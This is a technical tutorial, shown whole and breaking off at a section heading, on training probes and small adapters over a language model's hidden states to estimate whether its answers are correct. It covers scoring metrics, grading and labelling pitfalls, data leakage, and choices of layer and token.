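# Training probes and small adapters to predict whether a language model's answer is right

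## Predicting whether an answer is right, and how predictions are scored

A correctness estimator is a system trained to take a question and a language model's answer and estimate the probability that the answer is right. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) trained one on answers from Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot. The estimator used only the question, the answer and the numbers that BlenderBot computed while processing them. When BlenderBot was asked "What part of the body produces insulin?", it correctly named the pancreas, and the estimator gave that answer a 0.78 probability of being right. The estimator gave 0.73 to a wrong answer, in which BlenderBot said that Darth Vader's son is Anakin Skywalker, who is Vader himself.

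An estimate of this kind is useful because the tone of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is right. BlenderBot answered 29 percent of a set of trivia questions in a confident tone, and only 14 percent of those confident answers were right. A person or a program can use the estimated probability to decide whether to rely on an answer, check it or withhold it. Research on the subject appears under several names, and the survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) covers it under uncertainty estimation, confidence calibration and internal-state probing. The target model is the language model whose answers the estimator scores.

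### What a language model computes

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In most current models, every layer recomputes each token's vector from that vector and those of the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) uses OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, which each have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

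A hidden state can only reflect text the model has already read, so the state at the end of the question reflects the question alone, while the state at the end of the answer reflects both the question and the answer. *HARISSA* (2026), a system for running language models on local devices, trains a separate classifier on each of these states.

The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into next-token probabilities, which add up to one. The program running the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Numbers called weights determine how the model computes these probabilities. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights for a particular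 purpose by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

### Why a sentence's probability is not its probability of being correct

Next-token probabilities look like a ready-made measure of confidence. Multiplied together, they give the probability that the model will write the whole answer s, made of tokens s₁ to s_T, after the question x:

p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) · p(s₂ | x, s₁) · … · p(s_T | x, s₁, …, s_T₋₁)

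An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each at most 1, so it tends to shrink as the answer gets longer. If each token has probability 0.9, a ten-token answer has probability 0.35 and a twenty-token answer has probability 0.12, even if the extra ten tokens only restate the question.

Phrasing also makes prediction harder, because an answer's probability is split among the different ways of wording it. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" at probability 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1. The model gives Paris a total probability of 0.9, although the most likely wording has only 0.5.

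Factors other than truth can change a sentence's probability by several orders of magnitude. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7B gave the false sentence "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times that of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". "The Earth is flat" was nearly 18,000 times as probable as "The world is round and rotates", probably because people write the first sentence so often. Misspelling Kevin Durant's surname cut the probability of a true sentence about him by eleven orders of magnitude.

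Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens removes the mechanical effect of length, though Kuhn and colleagues point out that this has little theoretical justification. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) found that perplexity, a measure built on that average, generally did not predict correctness when models answered in their own words. Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems, because each option is a single letter. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that the letter probabilities of its largest models matched actual accuracy well. Kadavath and colleagues did not expect this to hold without visible options, where probability is split between phrasings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

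Adding up the probabilities of the different phrasings, as in the Paris example, measures how likely the model is to assert an answer, not how likely the answer is to be right. A model that has learned a common misconception may assert it nearly every time.

Sentence probability can still help predict correctness. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) compared the two on six benchmarks. Across answers to different questions from the same benchmark, the more probable answers were usually right more often, most clearly in mathematics. On an instruction-following test, base models (those without the later training that turns them into assistants) showed the reverse. Among repeated answers to one question, there was no consistent relation. The relation can reverse even when a model's weights stay the same. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*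 (Althoubi, 2026), a higher log-probability predicted a correct answer from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off, and a wrong answer with it on. Turning such a signal into a probability of being right therefore requires graded answers from the setting where it will be used.

### The task stated formally

Let x be the question, ŷ the target model's answer, and c the grade, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The estimator computes a number p between 0 and 1 from x and ŷ, as an estimate of

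P(c = 1 | x, ŷ)

This is binary classification, the task of sorting cases into two classes. The training data are graded examples, each made of a question, an answer and its grade. A standard training objective is the cross-entropy loss, which averages the following quantity over the examples:

−[c · log p + (1 − c) · log(1 − p)]

A wrong answer that gets 0.6 costs 0.92, and one that gets 0.9 costs 2.3 (with natural logarithms), so training punishes confident mistakes hardest.

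Any particular answer is either right or wrong, so a predicted probability of 0.7 is usually taken to mean that seven in ten of all the answers given 0.7 should be right. The probability depends on what the estimator can tell from its inputs. An estimator with better information may give the same answer a different probability, and both estimators can still be well calibrated.

It matters, then, what the inputs are. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, separate P(c = 1 | x, ŷ) from P(c = 1 | x), the chance of success before the model has produced any answer. (Their models reason before answering, and the estimate made afterwards takes in the reasoning too.) The two are linked by an average over the answers the model might give:

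P(c = 1 | x) = Σ p(ŷ | x) · P(c = 1 | x, ŷ), summed over all answers ŷ

Suppose 20 of 30 sampled answers to a question are right. An estimator that takes only the question as input should output about 0.67 every time. One that also takes the answer could ideally output values near 1 for the 20 right answers and near 0 for the 10 wrong ones.

The estimator takes one of three forms. A probe is a small classifier trained on the target model's hidden states while the model stays unchanged. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a small trainable addition to the model's weight matrices that changes the hidden states to make them more useful to the classifier. In a prompted judgement, the model receives the question, the answer and a further question such as "Is this answer correct?", and the estimate is the probability that the next token is "yes". With an adapter trained to make this judgement, the method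 is called LoRA + Prompt. The same judgement from a model without this training is called P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced. It is usually calculated as the probability of "true" divided by the sum of the probabilities of "true" and "false".

### AUROC, calibration error and the Brier score

In this example, an estimator scores one answer to each of five different questions. It gives the three right answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the two wrong ones 0.6 and 0.2.

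AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the estimator ranks right answers above wrong ones. With n₁ right and n₀ wrong answers,

AUROC = (number of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (n₁ · n₀)

and a tie counts as half a pair. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong prediction at random, bet that the right one has the higher confidence, and AUROC is how often you win. The example has 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. Five are in order, and the sixth is the right answer at 0.4 against the wrong one at 0.6. AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

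Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether the numbers can be taken at face value. It sorts the N answers into bins B₁ to B_M by their estimated probability, and compares the average estimate in each bin, conf, with the share of answers in it that are right, acc:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|, summed over the M bins

With two bins split at 0.5, the upper bin holds the predictions 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Their average is 0.733 and two of the three answers are right (0.667), so the gap is 0.067. The lower bin holds 0.4 and 0.2. Their average is 0.3 and one of the two answers is right (0.5), so the gap is 0.2. The average gap, weighted by bin size, is 3/5 × 0.067 + 2/5 × 0.2 = 0.12.

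ECE depends heavily on how the predictions are binned. With all five answers in a single bin, it drops to 0.04 because the errors cancel, and with each answer in its own bin, it rises to 0.36. Kapoor and colleagues use bins of equal width between 0 and 1, whereas Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so ECE values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

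The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

In the example, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36 for the right answers and 0.36 and 0.04 for the wrong ones. The score is therefore 0.86/5 = 0.172, and a lower score is better.

Two altered estimators show how the measures differ. One gives every answer 0.6, the average accuracy of the set, and the other halves each of the original five numbers.

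| Estimator | AUROC | ECE (two bins) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.172 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Original, halved | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.293 |

An estimator that always predicts the model's average accuracy has perfect ECE but cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes this degenerate case and reports both ECE and AUROC because of it. Halving every prediction keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC does not change, but the predictions become far too low. The order is enough for someone who only has time to check the most doubtful tenth of a model's answers, but someone who has to weigh the harm of a mistake also needs the predicted probabilities to be accurate.

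A published ECE can look good even if the estimator can't tell right answers from wrong ones. BlenderBot got just 4.8 percent of its test questions right, so an estimator that always gave a probability of 0.048 would have had an ECE of about zero. The estimator of Mielke and colleagues had an ECE of 0.018, and a variant that used none of BlenderBot's encoder or decoder hidden states had a lower one, 0.011. The full version did better on cross-entropy, which also rewards telling right answers from wrong ones, with 0.165 against 0.179 for the variant.

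The Brier score registers both qualities, as a line of algebra shows. If answers that get the estimate p are in fact right with frequency q, their average squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the calibration part, which is zero when the estimate equals the true frequency. The remainder, q(1 − q), is the refinement part, which is small when the estimator sorts answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The constant estimator has a calibration part of 0 and a refinement part of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so its Brier score is 0.24. Brier scores are hard to compare across tests of different difficulty because q(1 − q) depends on how often the model is right. A calibrated constant estimator scores 0.25 where the model is right half the time, but 0.046 on BlenderBot's trivia. Kadavath and colleagues had this problem on a programming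 test, where their small models failed so often that a low Brier score was easy to get.

The pairs of right and wrong answers that AUROC compares usually come from different questions, so an estimator can rank many of them correctly by recognising which questions are hard. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore also compares right and wrong answers to the same question, where recognising hard questions doesn't help.

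### Origins

Researchers were training classifiers to predict a model's errors before today's chatbots existed. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) used a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, whose only inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest answer probabilities. In the same year, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, by Jiang, Araki and colleagues, found that the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 matched their accuracy poorly, and Mielke and colleagues trained their estimator on BlenderBot's hidden states with 50,000 automatically graded answers. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to predict P(IK), the "probability that I know", from the question alone. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes in 2023 to classify single statements as true or false, and in 2024 Kapoor and colleagues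 compared probes with adapters and found that the adapters did better on questions without answer options. Newer models have since overtaken those in all of these studies, but probes are still in use. Both *HARISSA* and *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* train classifiers on hidden states to predict whether an answer will be correct.

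## Collecting answers and grading them

A set of graded examples is built in five steps: choosing questions with known answers, having the target model answer them, grading the answers, splitting them into training and test sets, and checking the labels. The estimator learns to predict whatever the labels record, so if many answers are marked wrong only because they were cut off at the length limit, it learns to detect long answers.

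### Choosing the questions

Public benchmarks supply questions with reference answers. Kapoor and colleagues drew about 20,000 training examples from 16 benchmarks and tested on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Some reference answers are flawed. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) checked 100 reference answers from the trivia set TriviaQA against online sources and found three that were wrong and five that omitted other acceptable answers. They also removed duplicate questions, and they dropped wordplay categories such as "Rhyme Time" from a set of Jeopardy clues.

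Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, since a program only has to compare one letter. But a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so some answers labeled "right" are lucky guesses. Removing the options turns the question into a free-text one, with the correct option as the reference answer. This only works if the question has a single right answer without its options, which rules out questions like "Which of these is a mammal?" Free-text answers are also much harder to grade.

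### Generating the answers

Greedy decoding, which Kapoor and colleagues used, gives one repeatable answer per question. Sampling gives several, often some right and some wrong, and the estimator can't tell which are right from the question alone. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, sampled 32 answers to each of 20,000 training questions, which gave them 640,000 answers but didn't add any new questions.

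Deleting duplicate answers can distort a model's apparent accuracy. If a model answers "Paris" 31 times and "Lyon" once, deleting duplicates leaves one right answer and one wrong one, so its accuracy appears to be 50 percent instead of 97 percent. Bhandari and colleagues still deleted duplicates, then balanced the classes. Wang and colleagues trained on the two most probable answers to each question and weighted each by its probability, which preserves the answers' relative frequencies and gives every question the same total weight.

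The answers should come from the target model itself. Some training sets use supplied text, such as Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements, and its wording can reveal the label. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, examined six benchmarks for detecting false answers. In four of them, the text given to the model contained both a right and a wrong answer. A baseline that only compared the wording of the answers, with no access to the model, reached an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.98 on those four. It scored about 0.50 on the other two, where models wrote their own answers. A probe that scores well on benchmarks with supplied answers may therefore be detecting phrasing.

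### Grading the answers

Exact match compares the answer with the reference as text, usually after some tidying. It seldom passes a wrong answer but fails many right ones. *TinyV* (2025) gives examples from mathematics, where a rule-based grader can fail "f(x)=2x" because the reference has extra spaces, or an interval because it lacks a plus sign before infinity. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based grader accepted only 22.2 percent of answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged right.

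String matching does much better when the prompt specifies the answer format. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) compared string matching with two language-model judges on 1,770 outcomes, and the judges agreed with it on 96.6 and 95.9 percent of them. Most disagreements involved answers the matching program could not parse, such as an answer line in bold type.

Substring match accepts any answer that contains the reference answer. It marks "NYC" wrong when the reference is "New York City", and it accepts a rambling answer that names several candidates if one of them is right. Researchers also use word-overlap scores such as ROUGE-L, which needs a cut-off between right and wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested ROUGE with the common cut-off of 0.3 on 200 hand-graded answers and found that ROUGE missed many of the errors that the human graders caught.

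A language-model judge grades each answer, given the question and a reference answer. In their prompt, Kapoor and colleagues present the answer as a student's and instruct the judge to ignore small differences in form and to fail a student who gives two different answers.

In 2024, researchers tested substring match, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as graders of Llama 2 13B Chat's answers to questions from five MMLU subjects, with the options removed. Some of the researchers also graded the answers by hand, and the team compared the accuracy Llama got under each method. Substring match differed from hand grading by 16.8 percentage points on average, GPT-3.5 by 8.7 and GPT-4 by 4.5. GPT-4 came within four points on four subjects but was off by 14.5 in philosophy, and GPT-3.5 did worse than substring match in anatomy and elementary mathematics.

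This test only compares totals. A grader that fails ten right answers and passes ten wrong ones gets the accuracy exactly right, yet gives the estimator 20 false labels. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared labels answer by answer. They had three small models answer 300 questions, graded all 900 answers by hand, and ran seven judges on them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

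kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two human graders reached a kappa of 0.81 on a subset of 300 answers. When GPT-5.4's prompt counted only contradictions and false details as errors, its kappa was between 0.62 and 0.78, depending on which model had written the answers. When the prompt also counted any detail that wasn't in the reference, its kappa fell to between 0.02 and 0.31. References in these sets are a few words long, so under that prompt a right answer with a true extra sentence counted as wrong. Claude Opus 4.7's results hardly changed between the two prompts. A longer version of the better prompt did not consistently improve results.

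In other audits, the judge erred mostly in one direction. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which covers legal questions, the judge was strict and failed correct answers that were not specific enough. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which covers data analysis, graders who could not see the judge's verdicts found the judge somewhat lenient. The percentages below are shares of all the answers in each audit.

| Audit | Judge agrees with people | Right answers marked wrong | Wrong answers marked right |
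|---|---|---|---|
| Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4, missing details count as errors | 57% | 42% | 0.4% |
| Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4, only contradictions and false details count | 86% | 8% | 5% |
| *Beyond Case Law* | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| *LongDS-Bench* | 93% | 2% | 5% |

Short answers are easier to judge. Wang and colleagues' models stopped at the end of the first line. In their TriviaQA sample, one author agreed with GPT-5.4's grades except where the reference answer was incomplete. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found near-human agreement even from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, on exam questions with one right answer and a reference answer. Small judges are less dependable on ordinary, wordier answers. In tests by Valjakka and colleagues, Llama 3 8B with the better prompt marked 117 wrong answers out of 300 from one model as correct.

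A sensible default is to grade letters and numbers in a fixed format by exact match, and free text with a strong judge model. Hand grading is too slow for a whole training set, but it is the only way to find out which way the judge is biased.

### Splitting by question

All the answers to a question have to go into the same set, either training or testing. If each question has four answers and a program assigns each answer at random, 80 percent to training and 20 percent to testing, about 99 percent of test answers (1 − 0.2³) will have at least one other answer to the same question in the training set. The estimator can then score well by memorizing which questions were hard, without learning anything that helps on new questions.

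Jan Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that this error, group leakage, inflated results in earlier versions of the work. Kirin now splits the data by question and checks the split in code. Kirin also computes confidence intervals by resampling questions instead of answers, because answers to the same question are not independent. Bhandari and colleagues keep at most one right and one wrong answer per question in their test sets, so that no question dominates the score. They use a third set of questions to choose layers and training settings.

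### Labels that record something else

Token limits can produce many false labels. Kirin first let a model write at most 224 tokens on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 60.6 percent of all its answers counted as right. Many of the others were marked wrong because they were unfinished. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2 percent were right, but this figure excludes answers without a readable final answer, so the two are not strictly comparable.

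The sign to look for is the truncation rate, the share of answers that stop because they hit the limit. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows how closely accuracy can follow it:

| Token limit | Answers cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

A token limit that suits one set of questions may not suit another. Althoubi allowed 32,768 tokens, which cut off less than 1 percent of answers on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 but up to 11 percent on the harder AIME, mostly from reasoning models. Discarding unfinished answers skews the data. On Kirin's logic puzzles, about a quarter of answers gave no readable result, usually because the model ran out of tokens on longer proofs, so dropping them removes hard questions. Raising the limit is better, though counting a truncated answer as wrong makes sense if the finished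 system will run with the same limit.

Requests for clarification cause a similar problem. A model asked about a person with a common name may ask which one is meant, and string matching then marks the reply wrong. Bhandari and colleagues found such requests in at most 1.35 percent of answers on TriviaQA, but in 4.0 to 21.7 percent on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. They trained their probes on TriviaQA, so the training data contained few "wrong" answers of this kind, which may partly explain why the probes did worse on PopQA. A separate "no answer" label keeps these cases out of the wrong class.

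Where the text ends can also leak the label. To test whether a probe could predict success before the answer appeared, Kirin cut each GSM8K solution at its final-answer line, or earlier if the correct number appeared earlier. But the correct number appears mostly in right solutions, so the position of the cut carried information about the label. This leak would show up in text length, and length features alone gave an AUROC of 0.69 on these solutions, though long solutions also go wrong more often for reasons unrelated to the cut. Cutting after a fixed number of tokens avoids the problem because the position doesn't depend on the reference answer.

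Models sometimes keep writing after they answer and give a second answer. Kirin's original grader used the last answer. When Kirin switched to grading the first, the AUROC of a text classifier that read the start of each solution fell from 0.77 to 0.52, while that of the probe on hidden states stayed near 0.77. Researchers have to choose which answer to grade before they compare methods.

### Unequal classes and noisy labels

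Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. An estimator that calls every answer right is then 90 percent accurate, so high accuracy is weak evidence that an estimator can tell right answers from wrong ones. The right answers also dominate the training loss, and there are only 100 wrong answers to learn from. Dropping 800 right answers balances the classes, but it wastes data and makes the estimated probabilities too low. Multiplying the odds, p/(1 − p), by 9, the ratio of right to wrong answers in the full set, corrects the estimates. For example, an output of 0.5 has odds of 1, which become 9, a probability of 0.9.

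AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so it does not shift with the class ratio. For this reason, Bhandari and colleagues kept the natural ratio in some of their test sets. But AUROC becomes unreliable when one class is tiny. On a test set of logic puzzles with about 19 wrong answers, Kirin measured an AUROC gain of 0.141 from adding hidden states, with a 95 percent interval from 0.004 to 0.290. Using four times as many questions narrowed the interval to between 0.056 and 0.169.

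Random grading errors pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share of answers labelled wrong that are in fact right. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b) · (true AUROC − 0.5)

Take an estimator with a true AUROC of 0.85 and a grader that flips 10 percent of labels at random.

| True answers | Labelled right | Labelled wrong | "Wrong" labels that are false | Measured AUROC |
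|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 right, 500 wrong | 500 | 500 | 10% | 0.78 |
| 900 right, 100 wrong | 820 | 180 | 50% | 0.67 |

In the second row, the grader marks 90 of the 900 right answers and 90 of the 100 wrong answers as wrong, so half of its "wrong" labels are false. With the same grader, a much larger share of the "wrong" labels are false when the target model is usually right, as strong models now are on many benchmarks.

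Label noise also distorts the probabilities the estimator learns. If 10 percent of labels are flipped at random, an answer with a true probability p of being right is labelled "right" with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, and the estimator learns to predict that number. This moves its outputs towards 0.5, though their order can stay the same. A strict judge lowers the outputs instead. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* rejected 15 percent of the answers that people accepted. If those rejections were random, an estimator trained on the judge's labels would give an answer that is certain to be right a probability of only about 0.85.

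Grading errors are rarely random, however. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show that random errors favour no method on average, but errors that share a cause with a method's scores bias the comparison. They compared eight confidence methods under seven ways of grading, and the ranking changed with the grader. Scores based only on answer length were competitive under word-overlap grading but came last under language-model judges. Word overlap tends to give long answers low marks, so any method that gives long answers low confidence looks better than it is. A trained estimator can learn the same bias from its labels, which will then inflate its results on a test set labelled by the same grader. Santilli and colleagues warn of a similar risk when one model serves as both judge and estimator.

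### Checks before training

1. Hand-grade 100 answers that the judge passed and 100 that it failed, without looking at its verdicts, and count the two kinds of error separately. Five errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent, so a sample this size finds only serious faults.
2. Count truncated and unreadable answers for each dataset. If there are more than a few percent, raise the token limit and generate the answers again.
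3. Read 50 answers labelled wrong and note every refusal, clarification request and formatting problem.
4. Search for questions that appear in both the training and test sets, including reworded copies.
5. Compute the AUROC of text length alone. If it is far from 0.5, read the longest answers labelled wrong to see whether they contain real mistakes.
6. Count the wrong answers in the test set. Kirin required at least 30 before running a test on GSM8K, and a first batch of 600 problems yielded only 21.

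## Training a probe on frozen hidden states

To train a probe, a program runs each graded question and answer through the target model once and saves the hidden states. Because the model stays frozen, researchers can reuse the saved states to train and compare many probes. Fitting a probe takes little compute. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) used 5,000 examples to test a probe at every layer of a model, which took about 30 seconds on one graphics processor. The results depend much more on the choice of layer, token and classifier than on the amount of compute.

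### The linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the list of weights, and w · h stands for w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … . The sigmoid turns a total of 0 into 0.5, a large positive total into nearly 1 and a large negative one into nearly 0. This classifier is called logistic regression.

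Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. For one example with grade c, a step of size η makes these changes:

w ← w − η(p − c)h

b ← b − η(p − c)

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, h = (0.9, 0.3), and the probe has w = (1.2, −0.8) and b = −0.1. The total is 1.08 − 0.24 − 0.1 = 0.74, so p is 0.68. If the answer was wrong, c is 0 and p − c is 0.68. A step of size 0.5 subtracts 0.34 × (0.9, 0.3) from the weights and 0.34 from the constant, which leaves w = (0.90, −0.90) and b = −0.44. The same hidden state now gives a total of 0.10 and a probability of 0.52, and the loss on this example falls from 1.13 to 0.74.

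Most researchers add an L2 penalty, which makes large weights costly:

objective = average cross-entropy + (λ/2) · (w₁² + w₂² + …)

The penalty shrinks every weight slightly at each step, by 5 percent when λ = 0.1 and the step size is 0.5. Many papers report C instead of λ. C is a setting in the Python library scikit-learn and equals 1/(λn) for n training examples. A smaller C means a stronger penalty, and the same C gives a weaker penalty on a larger training set.

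The inputs should be standardised first, by subtracting each input's mean over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation. The penalty treats all weights alike, but an input that varies by 0.01 needs a weight 100 times as large as one that varies by 1 to have the same effect. Without standardisation, the penalty would almost eliminate the effect of the input that varies less.

### Why thousands of inputs need a penalty

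A straight line can separate any three points in a plane, however they are labelled, unless the points lie on one line. A linear probe with d inputs can separate d + 1 examples in the same way. A probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers can therefore fit 4,097 examples perfectly even if the labels are random, so perfect accuracy on a training set of that size is no evidence that the probe has learned to predict whether an answer is right. Once a probe without a penalty on its weights has separated its training examples, it can keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger. This pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1, so its mistakes on new answers become very confident.

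Lee and colleagues measured how the regularization penalty affects probes trained on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Strengthening the penalty from C = 1 to C = 0.001 raised the average AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957 at the best layer and from 0.889 to 0.921 at the last layer.

Reducing the number of inputs also limits overfitting. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the hidden states vary most, while partial least squares uses the labels to find directions that separate right answers from wrong ones. On the base versions of the models, a probe on 100 principal components reached 0.929, a probe on five partial least squares directions reached 0.941, and a penalised probe on the whole state reached 0.952. High variance is a poor basis for choosing directions because the difference between the average state for right answers and the average for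 wrong ones accounted for less than 3 percent of the total variance. A few partial least squares directions beat the whole state only when there were 200 or fewer examples.

Whitening standardises the inputs and also removes the correlations between them, so every direction has equal variance. This amplified noise in directions where the states hardly vary, and AUROC fell to 0.790.

Training on shuffled labels is a useful check. Azaria and Mitchell's probe reached 86.4 percent accuracy on its training data with the real labels and 62.5 percent with shuffled ones. They concluded that it lacked the capacity to memorise the data. However, the network had over a million weights for about 5,000 statements, so a likelier explanation for the lower accuracy is that it was trained for only five passes through the data. Accuracy on new examples is the better test. Lee and colleagues' probes scored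 0.500 on held-out examples after training on random labels, as they should if nothing has leaked between the training and test sets.

### Choosing the layer

The layers near the input mostly represent the words themselves, and the last layer mostly serves to predict the next token, so Azaria and Mitchell tested several layers in between. They built 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, mostly from tables. A true statement gave a fact from the table, and a false one swapped in a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their probe was a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and its input was the hidden state at the end of the statement. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this with each topic as the test set. Half of the statements were true, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

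| Layer (of 32) | Accuracy, OPT-6.7B | Accuracy, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65% | 83% |
| 20 | 71% | 81% |
| 24 | 69% | 76% |
| 28 | 65% | 73% |
| 32 (last) | 64% | 71% |

The same network reached only 54 percent accuracy when its inputs came from BERT, an older and smaller language model, so it could not have reached high accuracy from wording alone. Accuracy also varied by topic. With Llama 2, it was 92 percent on cities and 69 percent on chemical elements.

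The best layer changed when OPT wrote the statements itself, and Azaria and Mitchell had no explanation for this. On 245 of these statements, which three people had checked, layer 28 did best, with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for layer 20. Results on supplied sentences are therefore not a reliable way to choose the layer for a model's own answers. The cut-off of 0.5 no longer suited the new statements either, because the probe classified about 70 percent of them as true when 49 percent were. At layer 28, raising the cut-off to about 0.88 increased accuracy from 64 to 71 percent.

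Probes on newer models also tend to work best near the middle layers. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the best layers were 14 for Llama 3.1 8B, 16 for Mistral 7B and 18 for Qwen2.5 7B. Always using the middle layer gave an average AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.918 for the last layer and 0.952 for the best layer in each case. Those tests used supplied answers, but Bhandari and colleagues also got their best results at around half depth when they probed three models' own answers.

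Training a probe on every layer takes little compute, so there is little reason to guess which layer is best. Cross-validation can compare the layers without using the test set. It splits the training data into, say, five parts, trains on four, scores on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been scored. All the answers to a question must stay in the same part. Neighbouring layers usually score almost the same, so the exact choice matters little. Lee and colleagues averaged the predictions of probes at the five best layers and got 0.954, barely more than the best single layer.

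### Choosing the token

Many early studies took the hidden state from the last token of the answer, because it reflects the whole answer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) showed that this can miss much of the available information. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…", the exact answer is "Hartford", and the last token belongs to the irrelevant text after it.

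Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from ten datasets, with no fixed answer length. After refusals were excluded, linear probes were trained at each position, with the layer for each position chosen on a validation set. The table gives AUROC for two of the models.

| Hidden state taken from | Mistral 7B Instruct, trivia | Mistral 7B Instruct, mathematics | Llama 3 8B Instruct, trivia | Llama 3 8B Instruct, mathematics |
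|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Using the exact answer improved predictions by 0.02 to 0.18. For Mistral on trivia, even the state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, gave better predictions than the state at the last token.

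The drawback is that a program must first find the exact answer in the model's output. Orgad and colleagues did this by prompting an instruction-tuned model with a few worked examples. If the original prompt asks for a fixed format, such as a final line that begins with "Answer:", text matching is enough.

The token just after the exact answer is a convenient alternative, and Orgad and colleagues found that it worked about as well. If the model gives only a short answer and then starts a new line, this token is the line break. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, trained probes on this token in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Their highest AUROC, 0.986, was for predicting whether Gemma would say "yes" when asked to check its own answer, not whether the answer was right. Gemma said "yes" to 98 percent of its right answers but also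 to 68 percent of its wrong ones, so its verdicts predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.65.

Averaging over all the tokens in a response avoids having to locate particular ones. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) compared the average, maximum and minimum over tokens on two models and three datasets. The average was best or tied for best every time, though it usually beat the maximum by no more than 0.02 and once by 0.08. The paper made these comparisons on attention measurements; for hidden states, Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that averaging over a long response would dilute the few tokens that matter most.

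### Choosing the input

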